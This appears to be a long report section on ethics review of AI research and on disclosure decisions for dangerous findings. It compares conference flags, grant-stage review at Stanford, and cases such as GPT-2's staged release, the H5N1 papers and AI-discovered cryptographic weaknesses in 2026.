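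Microsoft's best-known programmes are too old to have resulted from the NeurIPS pilot. The company formed its research ethics programme in 2013, seven years before the pilot, to protect people who take part in studies or whose data researchers use, according to Microsoft Research's *Ethics Review Program & IRB*. A company committee called Aether had also set up a review of sensitive uses of AI, which it later handed to the Office of Responsible AI. That office dates from 2019, according to the *Aether Committee* page on the website of Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer.

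DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee meets every two weeks to examine projects, papers and collaborations. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) traces the company's approach to its own operating principles and does not mention NeurIPS. It also does not give the committee's start date, so NeurIPS may have had some influence.

Their account does contain a good example of a review shaping a release plan. Before releasing AlphaFold, which predicts proteins' three-dimensional structures, DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts in biology, biosecurity, human rights and other fields. The company had considered leaving out low-confidence predictions, but the experts persuaded it to include them with clear labels. They also concluded that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to cause harm, and many argued for free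 access. The committee then endorsed publishing the code and a public database, which grew to more than 200 million structures. This is the company's own account of one of its proudest projects, and the consultation led it to expand the release rather than restrict it.

Stanford's programme, the Ethics and Society Review, began in 2020. Michael Bernstein, one of its founders, traced it in the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A* to an email about a rejected grant application, in which the philosopher Debra Satz remarked that institutional review boards consider risks to human subjects but not to society. In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) discussed the NeurIPS rules as an example of a requirement that comes only at the end of the research, but they took their inspiration from Microsoft's 2013 programme.

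The chairs may still have been right. Employees who wanted an internal review could have cited NeurIPS when arguing for one without leaving a public record. People also move ideas between institutions. For example, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan of Microsoft Research co-wrote the retrospective on the 2021 NeurIPS ethics review and later helped design an impact assessment for company researchers. But such influence is weaker than the chairs' statement implies.

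The research behind that assessment suggests that any influence on companies had not reached many of their researchers by 2023. For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2024) interviewed 25 people with experience at 12 technology companies. Many described formal sessions for thinking up a project's benefits but nothing similar for its harms, which one said were left to "side chatter". Where companies had a process for considering harms, it usually began when they were about to release code or build the research into a product.

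Sixteen of the 25 interviewees said they started thinking about a conference's impact statement only near the deadline. All but two confused the effects of research on society with research integrity or the protection of study participants. One junior researcher had worried about misuse of a face-swapping algorithm, especially by people under 18, but said nothing because the manager was excited about it. Another had published a paper describing the limitations of some models, then found that a product team had already built them into new features. "[Product teams] won't wait for our publications," this researcher said. The interviewers recruited partly through their own contacts, so the numbers are weak evidence about the industry as a whole. But the interviews do show why conferences have trouble influencing company research, since a company may be using a method before any outside reviewer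 reads about it.

### Reviewing projects before they receive money

Applicants to a large AI grant programme at Stanford attach a statement, often about a page long, describing their project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then set out principles for reducing those risks and explain how their project's design follows them. The founders added the part about principles and design because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

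The grant programme first picks the proposals it wants to fund. At least two academics then read each one, one from a related field and one with a different perspective, and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and can ask applicants for changes. As a last resort, it can recommend against funding, though the grant programme makes the final decision. Researchers get no money until the review is complete.

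In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, 6 for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for more work on all 6 large proposals and 10 of the small ones, and in the end supported all 41. For 26 of the 35 small projects, panellists raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned.

Lead researchers on 23 of the small projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the review again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. But only 4 of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a specific change they had made, and one of these groups had reorganised its research around privacy. Six more expected the review to affect their work later, and five saw no effect. The remaining researcher could not act on the panel's advice because it concerned data the team had already collected.

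The Stanford figure of 25% (4 of 16) doesn't show that early review works better than flags at ICLR, where the figure was 17%, because the Stanford researchers described their own conduct, while Nishi and colleagues compared documents. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledged that they had no measure of what applicants would have done without the review, and that some had chosen the grant programme because it included the review.

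Two of their examples show how much the results of a review can differ. One team planned an AI tutor that would try to keep students engaged over the long term. The panel pointed out that the tutor could learn to concentrate on students who were unlikely to drop out anyway. The team promised to work with experts in educational equity, test the tutor on diverse groups, and design it on the assumption that a teacher was in the room. Another team was developing a way to detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use to monitor staff. After a meeting and a further exchange, the team promised that every paper would explain why its privacy protections mattered. By the standard Nishi and colleagues applied, the tutoring team changed its research, while the stress team mainly promised to discuss the issue in its papers.

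By November 2024 the programme had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million. Stanford HAI (2024), the institute that runs the grants, wrote in a letter to the US National Science Foundation that bias came up as a risk in 80% of projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. The letter gave no count of projects that had changed or of promises that researchers had kept.

The main burden is on experts' time. If two experts read each proposal, 4,000 proposals would need 8,000 readings before any meetings. David Magnus, another of the founders, called scale the biggest challenge and said that 400 or 4,000 proposals would be quite different from 35 or 40. Large funders have managed by sorting proposals first. In the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme, every proposal in line for funding went through an ethics procedure, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics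 experts*. Applicants filled in a checklist. At the European Research Council, staff generally screened proposals that raised no immediate issue, and outside experts examined those that needed a closer look.

The United States may follow, since the CHIPS and Science Act directs the National Science Foundation to consider ethics and safety when judging proposals, according to UIDP's *Contemporary Concerns* (2024). Stanford HAI suggested adding one or two people to the foundation's existing panels, which may take less time than setting up a separate review. It also wanted applicants to describe possible harms alongside benefits. Prunkl and colleagues noted that funders' usual questions give applicants little reason to volunteer a risk.

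Early review is likely to fail in two ways. Applicants may promise safeguards and forget them once funded. Stanford planned to revisit the promises in researchers' annual grant reports, which would catch some forgotten promises if someone checked the reports against the work. Funders also can't require review of people who don't need their money, including most company laboratories. Bernstein and colleagues suggested that a company could attach a similar review to something its researchers must request, such as permission to hire.

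Nishi and colleagues proposed that conferences require authors to submit their plans for ethics review before they may submit a full paper. This would reach company researchers who want to publish. But conferences would also have to review many projects that never become papers, and authors would have to reveal ideas before they have results, which some are reluctant to do. When Deng and colleagues looked for company researchers to test their assessment on current projects, some refused for fear that a competitor would publish first, and the team ended up recruiting interns.

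### Carrying flags to the next venue

The other main proposal from Nishi and colleagues deals with authors who resubmit a paper elsewhere without addressing a criticism. A rejected paper usually gets new reviewers, who may miss a problem that an earlier reviewer noticed. Under the proposal, authors would have to tell the next conference, in confidence, that a reviewer had flagged the paper, what type of concern it was, and whether they had changed the research or disputed the point. An independent ethics reviewer would examine the concern, while the technical reviewers and area chairs would learn nothing about the earlier scores, reviews or venue.

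The secrecy is necessary because knowing about a rejection can prejudice reviewers. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 133 master's students, junior PhD students and recent graduates. Each reviewed one of 19 unpublished papers, believing that good work would earn a place as a reviewer for ICML. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that a similar venue had already rejected the paper they were reviewing. This group scored papers 0.78 points lower than the others did on a ten-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). The participants were novices and never discussed the papers with other reviewers, so experienced committees may be less affected. But the researchers estimated that about 35% of reviewers at ICML 2020 were fairly junior volunteers, and every paper there had at least one. An old ethics flag might prejudice such reviewers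 more than a plain rejection, though nobody has tested this.

Some authors already fear this bias. In *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,385 people involved in conference reviewing. About 30% said they sometimes avoid conferences that publish every submission and review. Of the 411 who explained why, 235 mentioned resubmission bias. If only some conferences asked about old flags, authors whose papers had been flagged could submit to the others.

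Conferences have tried similar rules for ordinary reviews. In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to declare what they had changed in previously rejected papers, and IJCAI, a general AI conference, required them to attach the old reviews. ICFP, a conference on functional programming, let authors upload past reviews but dropped the option after a year in which none did.

ACL Rolling Review has the most complete system for tracking resubmissions. Authors who resubmit must link to the earlier version and answer every criticism, and it desk-rejects papers that hide their history. Where possible, the paper returns to its original reviewers. New reviewers see the old reviews only after submitting their own, which limits the bias that Stelmakh and colleagues measured. The system works because one organisation holds all the records, so it doesn't cover a paper that moves from ICLR to NeurIPS.

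NeurIPS could look up a paper's history at ICLR, where everything is public, but not at a venue that keeps its rejected papers private. Even with ICLR's data, a conference that relied on software alone would have wrongly accused many authors of hiding a flag. When Nishi and colleagues checked their 601 best matches by hand, 155 (26%) were not resubmissions of the flagged paper.

The number of flags is another difficulty. About 74% of the flagged papers in the study were rejected or withdrawn. If that rate held for the 1,100 papers flagged at ICLR 2026 and authors resubmitted them all, other conferences would receive about 820 papers. They would need 164 ethics reviewers to handle five papers each, the most that NeurIPS asks of a reviewer. In 2022 NeurIPS invited 328 people to be ethics reviewers, and 128 agreed.

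Much of that effort would go to unwarranted flags. Conferences could limit what they pass on to concerns that an ethics reviewer had confirmed, which in the 2022 NeurIPS datasets track would have meant 31 papers instead of 81. But to save time, some conferences hold ethics reviews only for papers they might accept, so the rejected papers this rule is meant to track would often have no confirmed concerns to pass on. To use the rule, these conferences would have to run ethics reviews on papers they didn't intend to publish, mainly for the benefit of the next venue.

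## Deciding how much of a dangerous finding to publish

Ethics reviewers mostly ask authors to add text to their papers. A few papers, though, contain text that a reader could use to break into computers, make a disease deadlier or imitate someone's voice. Their authors have to decide how much to release, when, and to whom.

"Disclosure" can mean publishing information that could help someone do harm, such as working attack code, or reporting that a system has a dangerous capability so that others can prepare. A norm could restrict the publication of attack code and still require the report. OpenAI did something like this on September 1, 2026, when it announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would at first get its most powerful cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers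 ahead of IPOs* (2026).

A detailed warning helps defenders most, but it also shows attackers what is possible and where to look. Companies may also have commercial reasons to advertise a model's power. Axios reported that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. A company's report of a dangerous capability is more credible if someone outside the company has tested the model.

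### How publication helps attackers and defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives a way to judge whether a publication would prevent more misuse than it causes. It covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the other benefits of open science, so a paper that fails the test might still be worth publishing.

Publishing a finding helps attackers less if they would have learned of it anyway, by discovering it themselves or getting it from one another. They also have to notice the research, understand it and have whatever else they need to apply it. Publication therefore makes the most difference to attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it.

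Different parts of a release help different people. A scientific insight is most useful to experts, who can write their own code. Code helps people with less skill, and a trained model's weights help people who cannot afford to train their own. A research group can therefore publish an idea but withhold the parts that would help the least skilled attackers.

Authors often argue that withholding a finding is pointless because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument and want researchers to ask which decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". That is the right question for anyone writing a rule, but a single laboratory cannot make its competitors follow its decision. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, reported that the model could find thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and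 limited public access to it. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) report in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that OpenAI released a model with comparable abilities the same month.

Publishing a dangerous finding helps defenders if they did not already know about the danger and can understand the research. They also need people to work on a fix, a fix that works, and a way to get it to everyone at risk. Even then, attackers may learn from the defence. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", which introduced Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, found that once a detector had filtered out the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same filtering.

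### Software flaws and other dangers

Most of these points favor publishing software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Attackers are also likely to find a flaw themselves, since this is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. Security researchers expect to publish flaws eventually, but they have long argued about whether to do so at once, which forces a careless company to act, or to tell the company first and publish after an agreed delay.

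This habit worked less well when a computer security researcher applied it to door locks. In 2003 he published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. He acknowledged that the only complete fix was to replace the system with one that had no master key, which building owners all over the world would have had to do by hand.

For some dangers, there may be no remedy to publish. Scientists have never produced a vaccine against HIV, so a paper on making a similar virus might help attackers without helping anyone develop a defence. Nuclear research is an even clearer case, because a centrifuge design can help someone make a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a shelter.

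Shevlane and Dafoe argued that misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social habits, which are harder to change than software. In 2019, for example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, which worked because people recognise one another by voice. Software might detect such a fake, but a phone company would have to monitor calls to use it, and it would sometimes flag real people. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good for security "in a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing software flaws does. They based this on a comparison of examples and did not measure the effects.

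AI has since weakened some assumptions behind the software case. Anthropic wrote in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that language models now find so many bugs that people struggle to check and fix them all. If patches take longer, a fixed delay before publication protects fewer users. Happe and colleagues write that people need much less skill to attack a network with an AI agent than with older tools, which widens the Goldilocks zone. They expect attackers to benefit more in the short term, though defenders may eventually gain from cheap testing of their own systems.

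### A paper on poisoned milk

A 2005 study shows how the framework applies to a single paper. Its authors wanted to show how to protect the American milk supply, and they calculated that releasing a small amount of botulinum toxin at one dairy plant could kill 400,000 people. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper against the wishes of the US health department. The journal argued in an editorial that the public should know about the danger and that open inquiry makes people safer, according to Holtcamp (2012), in *One Study, Two Paths*.

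Attackers had thought of poisoning food before the paper appeared. In 1984 a cult in Oregon contaminated salad bars with *Salmonella* and made 751 people ill. But an attacker could have learned from the paper's calculations how much damage a small amount of toxin could do at one point in the supply chain. The attacker would still have had to get the toxin and spread it, which the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had tried and failed to do. The paper would have helped with planning, which was probably not the hardest part.

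The defenders in this case were easy to identify. Dairies and regulators could change how they guard and process milk, and the authors could have warned them privately. The journal's argument about informing the public is weaker, since people who drink milk can do little to protect it. Publicity might, however, have put pressure on a dairy that ignored a private warning. Delaying publication while the dairies acted, then leaving out the figures most useful to an attacker, would probably have kept most of the benefit.

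### The options between publication and silence

Authors and editors can choose from at least six approaches:

| Option | Benefit | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Anyone can check the work, build on it or prepare a defence | Attackers get all of it too | Attackers act before a fix exists or has spread |
| Omitted details | Readers learn the result without the instructions | Other researchers cannot reproduce it | Skilled readers fill the gap, or people with a good reason cannot get the details |
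| Delay | Others have time to study the danger and prepare | Science slows down, and authors may lose credit | Another group publishes first, or nobody uses the time |
| Coordinated disclosure | People who can fix the weakness hear about it first | Users do not know that they are at risk | Nobody can fix it, the people warned do nothing, or the news leaks |
| Managed access | Vetted researchers and defenders can use the full work | Someone must do the vetting, and outsiders are excluded | No one has the authority to vet, or a vetted user leaks it |
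| Silence | Attackers get no help from the authors | Nobody can check the result or prepare for it | Attackers find it themselves and surprise the defenders |

Authors can combine these approaches. They might warn a software company, wait for a patch, then publish the paper but share the attack code only with vetted users. They have fewer choices if they think about the danger late, because a finished manuscript is very hard to keep from spreading, and many machine learning authors post a preprint before any reviewer sees the work. Authors who withhold code or data also have to explain why to reviewers who expect reproducible results.

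### GPT-2 and the staged release

The best-known early attempt to hold back an AI model came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a system that wrote plausible text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news articles, product reviews and online comments, so it withheld the weights of the larger versions at first and released them in stages. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security.

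Critics also used arguments from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month, while OpenAI was taking several months. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised the delay, saying that such models were not dangerous. When he later released his own team's model, he said that such models were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness.

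The students' result was good evidence that a capable team could copy the model within months. It was much weaker evidence that an ordinary fraudster could, who might lack the training and computing power. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly argued that some governments that run disinformation campaigns may not need published research, but many less capable groups do.

The analogy with software flaws was also weak because a security researcher delays publication so that a particular company can write a patch, and no company could have patched people's tendency to believe what they read. OpenAI's delay gave others time to study the problem, but nobody had a specific job to do.

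OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, nine months after announcing it. People later misused language models in much the way OpenAI had feared, although its caution can look excessive now that anyone can download far stronger models. Happe and colleagues describe covert campaigns in which groups thought to work for governments used language models to sway public opinion and rewrite real news articles with a political slant. In March 2025 Anthropic reported an influence operation that ran about 100 fake social media accounts. These cases came years later and involved better models, so they don't show whether delaying GPT-2's full release prevented any harm.

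Companies still release models in stages, but the delay is more useful when the danger is a cyberattack. If people who maintain important software are among the trusted testers of a model like Astra, they can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers get the same abilities.

### How many papers biology journals flagged

Biologists faced the problem long before AI researchers did. In 2001 Australian scientists trying to develop a contraceptive for rodents reported that a mouse virus they had altered killed even immunised mice. Critics worried that someone could use the same method on smallpox. After that year's terrorist attacks, pressure grew for biologists to police their own publications. In 2003 a group of 32 editors, mostly from American journals, agreed to modify or reject papers if "the potential harm of publication outweighs the potential societal benefits".

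Biology journals have hardly ever flagged manuscripts as security risks. Rappert (2014) collected the available counts in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* After adopting the 2003 guidelines, the journals of the American Society for Microbiology sent only 3 of a sample of 16,000 manuscripts for extra biosecurity review. The Nature Publishing Group flagged 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008, about one in 2,600, and rejected none of them for that reason. NeurIPS reviewers in 2021 flagged papers more than 70 times as often as the Nature Publishing Group had, though for any kind of ethical concern.

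The low counts could mean that few papers are dangerous. A study of 734 research registrations at the US National Institutes of Health, which Holtcamp describes, provides some support for this. The investigators initially flagged 1.6% as possibly of serious concern, but on closer inspection found none whose data or products anyone could readily use to harm the public.

Editors may also fail to recognise a dangerous paper. In a survey of 400 life-science journals, 155 responded, and only 7.7% of those had a written policy on dual-use research. One editor had reviewed such papers without having heard the term. Another seemed to think a dual-use policy meant two methods of peer review. Editors also lack access to secret information. The mouse virus paper's authors and editors could not see what governments knew about who might have smallpox, so they could not fully judge the risk.

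Rappert adds that the people who set up these reviews described the procedure but never explained how to weigh future benefits against future harms. An editor without a method for comparing them will find it easier to publish, since the paper usually sets out the benefits and the harm is hypothetical.

According to *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, editors and outside advisers eventually approved even the most controversial papers, which described reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, altering two kinds of bird flu and synthesising horsepox virus. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* reports that editors have usually asked authors of such papers for more detail about their safety precautions and often printed an editorial on the work's scientific value.

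### The influenza papers of 2011 and 2012

In late 2011 editors tried to withhold part of the research on H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but kills many of those it does infect. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had altered the virus so that it spread more easily between ferrets. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that Fouchier had already announced his result at a conference and called it "very bad news". The result was therefore public before anyone had decided what to do about the methods.

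Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, reviewed both. In December all 23 members voted to recommend that the journals remove key details and make them available only to researchers who needed them. The journals agreed, though they had no legal duty to do so. *Science* did so on the condition that the government produce a "written, transparent plan" for sharing the details with every responsible scientist who asked. Meanwhile, influenza researchers paused their experiments.

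The government never found a way to do this. Holtcamp quotes Ken Berns, a member of the board, as saying that no agency was willing to take on the job and no good international mechanism existed. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* concluded that no authority was both able and willing to decide who should receive the information, because one paper came from a team in the Netherlands and the other was going to an international journal. A presidential directive from 1985 also limited the American government to either classifying research or leaving it open.

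In February 2012, after a meeting at the World Health Organization, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The American board then looked at revised manuscripts and reversed its advice. In most accounts, the board changed its advice because there was no system for sharing the details, but it had also decided that the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed. *Nature* published its paper in May and *Science* followed in June.

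The editors had chosen managed access, but no organization existed to run it. No journal could have set up an international vetting system in a few weeks, with two finished papers waiting and the press already calling. The US government reached a similar conclusion in March 2012 and began requiring its agencies to review the research they fund for these risks, starting at the proposal stage. The policy did not cover research funded by anyone else.

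*Science* handled this better in October 2025, when it published a study of how AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that DNA suppliers' screening software would miss them. The researchers, from Microsoft and other organisations, had worked with suppliers to improve the software before publishing. Researchers who need the sensitive data and methods can apply to a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. Readers who mistrust the nonprofit's judgement still have to accept some of the paper's claims without checking them.

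### Cryptography before and after AI

In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers on cryptography to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's code-making and code-breaking agency, for review before publishing them. Authors remained free to ignore the agency's advice.

By 2026 AI systems were finding weaknesses in cryptography, and companies had to decide case by case what to release. Anthropic made three such announcements within five months, the last of them jointly with OpenAI:

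| | July 2026 | November 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Attacks on a proposed signature scheme and a weakened cipher | A theoretical quantum attack on newer standards | Weaknesses in cryptography now in use |
| Practical danger | None to systems in use | None at present | No "immediate threat to the public" |
| Who heard first | The scheme's designers, the US government and industry partners | Several outside cryptographers | The US government |
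| What the companies published | Full papers | The mathematical results | That the weaknesses exist, but not the methods |

The July attack was on HAWK, a proposed way for computers to prove that a message or website is authentic. Experts had examined HAWK for two years. In about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halved the strength of its keys. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published the full attack in July. Publishing was an easy decision because nobody was using HAWK yet and it had entered a public competition meant to find such flaws. Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model found a flaw with immediate real-world effects.

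The July work also showed that a company may not know at first how dangerous a finding is. The model took a week to develop its attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct.

In November, Anthropic gave its new results to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), 21 cryptographers who advise on how to disclose a break in a code. They had two weeks to study the results before publication. The results concerned lattices, the mathematical structures behind several "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. CIRG explained in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the new attack would need a large quantum computer and far more computation than the best earlier attacks on those standards. Publishing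 the results gave attackers nothing they could use and let other cryptographers start looking for improvements.

### The joint statement of December 2026

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had consulted the US government about what to disclose and when. They wrote that the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. They withheld their methods, the names of the affected systems, and the exact dates of the discoveries.

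Shevlane and Dafoe's framework supports this choice fairly well. Other people may well find such weaknesses, since two companies did so separately. Organisations can protect themselves by switching to the post-quantum standards, but this takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years to switch and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. If they had published the methods at once, attackers could have used them against everyone who had not yet switched, but if they had stayed silent, others would have had less reason to hurry. System owners can also install a replacement without understanding the attack, whereas GPT-2's readers had no such fix available.

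The warning caused confusion at first. On December 2 the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their switch, citing what it called recent discoveries but not naming the systems affected. Eight large technology companies backed the call. The same day, the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, and other reporters found that people were struggling to make sense of the messages. Bitcoin's price plunged and shares in cybersecurity companies soared. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, wrote that rumours of AI companies keeping such discoveries secret had been circulating for some time.

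*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that by the weekend an American official was assuring the press that "people don't need to hoard food". The companies could have avoided some of the confusion by explaining sooner that the findings were separate from the lattice papers Anthropic had published that Monday, and that the new standards did not share the weaknesses. They explained this on December 5, and an attacker would have gained little from hearing it three days earlier. Naming the affected systems would have been a harder decision, because owners could have replaced the weakest ones first but attackers would have known where to search.

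Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, supported caution in disclosing such discoveries but warned against slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026) argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that nobody can assume a few AI laboratories will be able to contain mathematical discoveries. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), had welcomed public advances in code-breaking because they came while the world was choosing new standards. His argument fits HAWK, which designers could still change or drop, but it fits the December findings less well because they concern systems that people still rely on.

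The December statement contains nothing that outside cryptographers can check, unlike the July and November results. After the lattice papers, CIRG had urged AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. Such a list would help engineers choose what to install, and the companies could publish it without describing a successful attack. It would also help attackers somewhat, by showing them which systems to avoid.

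Coordinated disclosure normally ends on an agreed date, when the researcher publishes whether or not everyone has installed the fix. Anthropic and OpenAI gave no date or condition for releasing their methods. Waiting for every organisation to switch could take many years, because some old devices may never get an update. Even after a complete switch, publishing the methods could expose messages that someone had already intercepted and stored.

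## Whether conferences could set the norm on dangerous capabilities

Anthropic and OpenAI decided what to publish about their cryptographic findings after consulting the US government, and no conference or journal took part. But venues already have rules for authors who find a security flaw or release a model that people could misuse. A conference could extend those rules to dangerous capabilities, which are AI abilities that could enable large-scale harm, such as through cyberattacks or weapons development.

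### What venues ask today

The code of ethics in NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026) has a rule on safeguards for models with a high risk of misuse. Under another clause, authors who expose a security flaw should follow "the responsible disclosure procedures of the system owners", which normally means warning the owner before publishing.

The NeurIPS disclosure clause works better for a flaw in one company's product than for a dangerous capability of an AI model. If researchers discover that a freely downloadable model can help someone plan a cyberattack, its developer can't recall the copies, and the people in danger don't own the model. NeurIPS also sets no deadline for contacting the owner of a flawed system.

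The USENIX Security Symposium, one of the four leading computer security conferences, is stricter. For 2026, it required every paper to include an "Ethical Considerations" appendix of up to one page. Authors had to identify everyone the research or its publication might affect, including themselves. They also had to list the harms they had and had not reduced, and explain why they did the research and why they wanted to publish it. USENIX told authors and reviewers that the most ethical choice is sometimes "not to publish the research after it is complete".

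USENIX expected authors who discovered a flaw to report it immediately to the people who could fix it, because attackers might find it too. If a flaw affected many organisations, authors could report it through a coordinating body such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). USENIX could reject a paper if its authors had not reported the flaw before submission and had no convincing ethical reason for waiting.

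| | NeurIPS 2026, main track | USENIX Security 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion of harm | Checklist answers | Separate appendix; possible desk rejection if it is missing or inadequate |
| Security flaws | Follow the system owner's procedure | Report on discovery, or justify a delay |
| Code and data | Encouraged | Required at submission, unless authors explain why they cannot share them |
| Decision to publish | No separate explanation | Authors must explain it |

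USENIX accepted the risk of misuse as a reason to withhold code, at least until defences were in place. But an author could easily miss this exception, because under the *Ethics and open science policy*, USENIX will immediately reject even a conditionally accepted paper if its authors do not share their materials publicly and permanently. Authors could also ask USENIX to delay publishing a paper until the conference opened on August 12, almost seven months after the final papers from the first round were due.

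USENIX first required an ethics section in 2025. *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, reports that many authors were unprepared and that the conference rejected more than 20% of papers in that year's first round, mainly because the section was missing. They interviewed 20 security researchers, half of them senior. Several warned that too much regulation would lead to mere compliance, such as having a language model write the section. Volunteers for such interviews probably care more about ethics than most of their colleagues do, so the warning did not come mainly from people hostile to the rules.

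*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) claims that major AI conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, "do not systematically assess dual-use risks or impose conditions on publication", but cites no evidence for this. The claim about conditions is wrong, since NeurIPS has accepted papers subject to ethical conditions. The claim about assessment is fair if "systematically" means that someone qualified examines every paper for possible misuse. NeurIPS asks all authors about safeguards and all reviewers about ethics, but a specialist sees a paper only if somebody flags it, and two committees reading the same papers mostly flagged different ones. ICML expects authors to discuss the risks of their work and give reasons for their decisions, but only encourages them to propose ways of reducing those risks.

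### Recognising misuse and doing something about it

Researchers who build AI agents for breaking into computer systems can hardly overlook that their work could be misused. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 whose main contribution was such an agent. They found 35 by searching the Scopus database in June 2026 and another 19, mostly preprints, among papers that cited two influential early studies. They excluded papers that only tested what existing models can do, so their results don't describe research that only measures dangerous capabilities.

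One researcher coded each paper on eleven points, including whether it mentioned misuse, who could get the agent, and whether it gave defenders any advice. That researcher discussed difficult cases with a second researcher. Two language models then applied the same rules, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement.

Authors mentioned possible misuse in 31 papers (57%) but reported a concrete countermeasure in only 8 (15%). The countermeasures Happe and Cito counted were reporting a flaw to those responsible, restricting access to the agent for security reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to language models. The share rises to 33% if general security advice also counts. By contrast, authors described precautions to protect their own experiments in 91% of the papers.

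Authors published the agent's code in 21 papers and included attack instructions for the model in another 6, so half the papers gave attackers something they could use directly. Authors said in only 4 papers that they were withholding code or restricting access for security reasons.

The study may understate what authors did, because it covers only what they wrote. Some may have warned a company privately or withheld their code without explaining why. Happe and Cito also tried the most generous assumptions, counting all unexplained silence about code as a precaution and all general advice as a countermeasure. On that count, authors took some precaution in 38 papers (70%), a much higher share than without those assumptions. But nobody knows how many of the authors who said nothing about their code were thinking about security.

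Most of the papers also predate the 2026 rules at security conferences, so they can't show whether those rules work. Happe and Cito expect authors to comply mainly by writing more, because the rules focus on documentation. None of the six security conferences they compared required every paper to discuss misuse.

*The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how many papers an automatic search for dangerous work might find. The study covered the titles and abstracts of 52,713 biology preprints posted on bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025. Software searched them for terms from American and international lists of sensitive organisms and techniques, and kept 2,361. A language model, GPT-4.1, then scored each of the latest 1,000 of these three times, from 0 to 5 on 17 signs of dual-use risk, such as changes in which species a virus can infect.

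The researchers flagged 232 papers that averaged at least 3 on any of the 17 signs. At the same rate, all 2,361 papers would have yielded about 548 flags, or 1% of the preprints. That is more than 25 times the rate at which the Nature Publishing Group's editors had flagged biology manuscripts for security concerns, so the software was far more sensitive than the editors, or far less discriminating.

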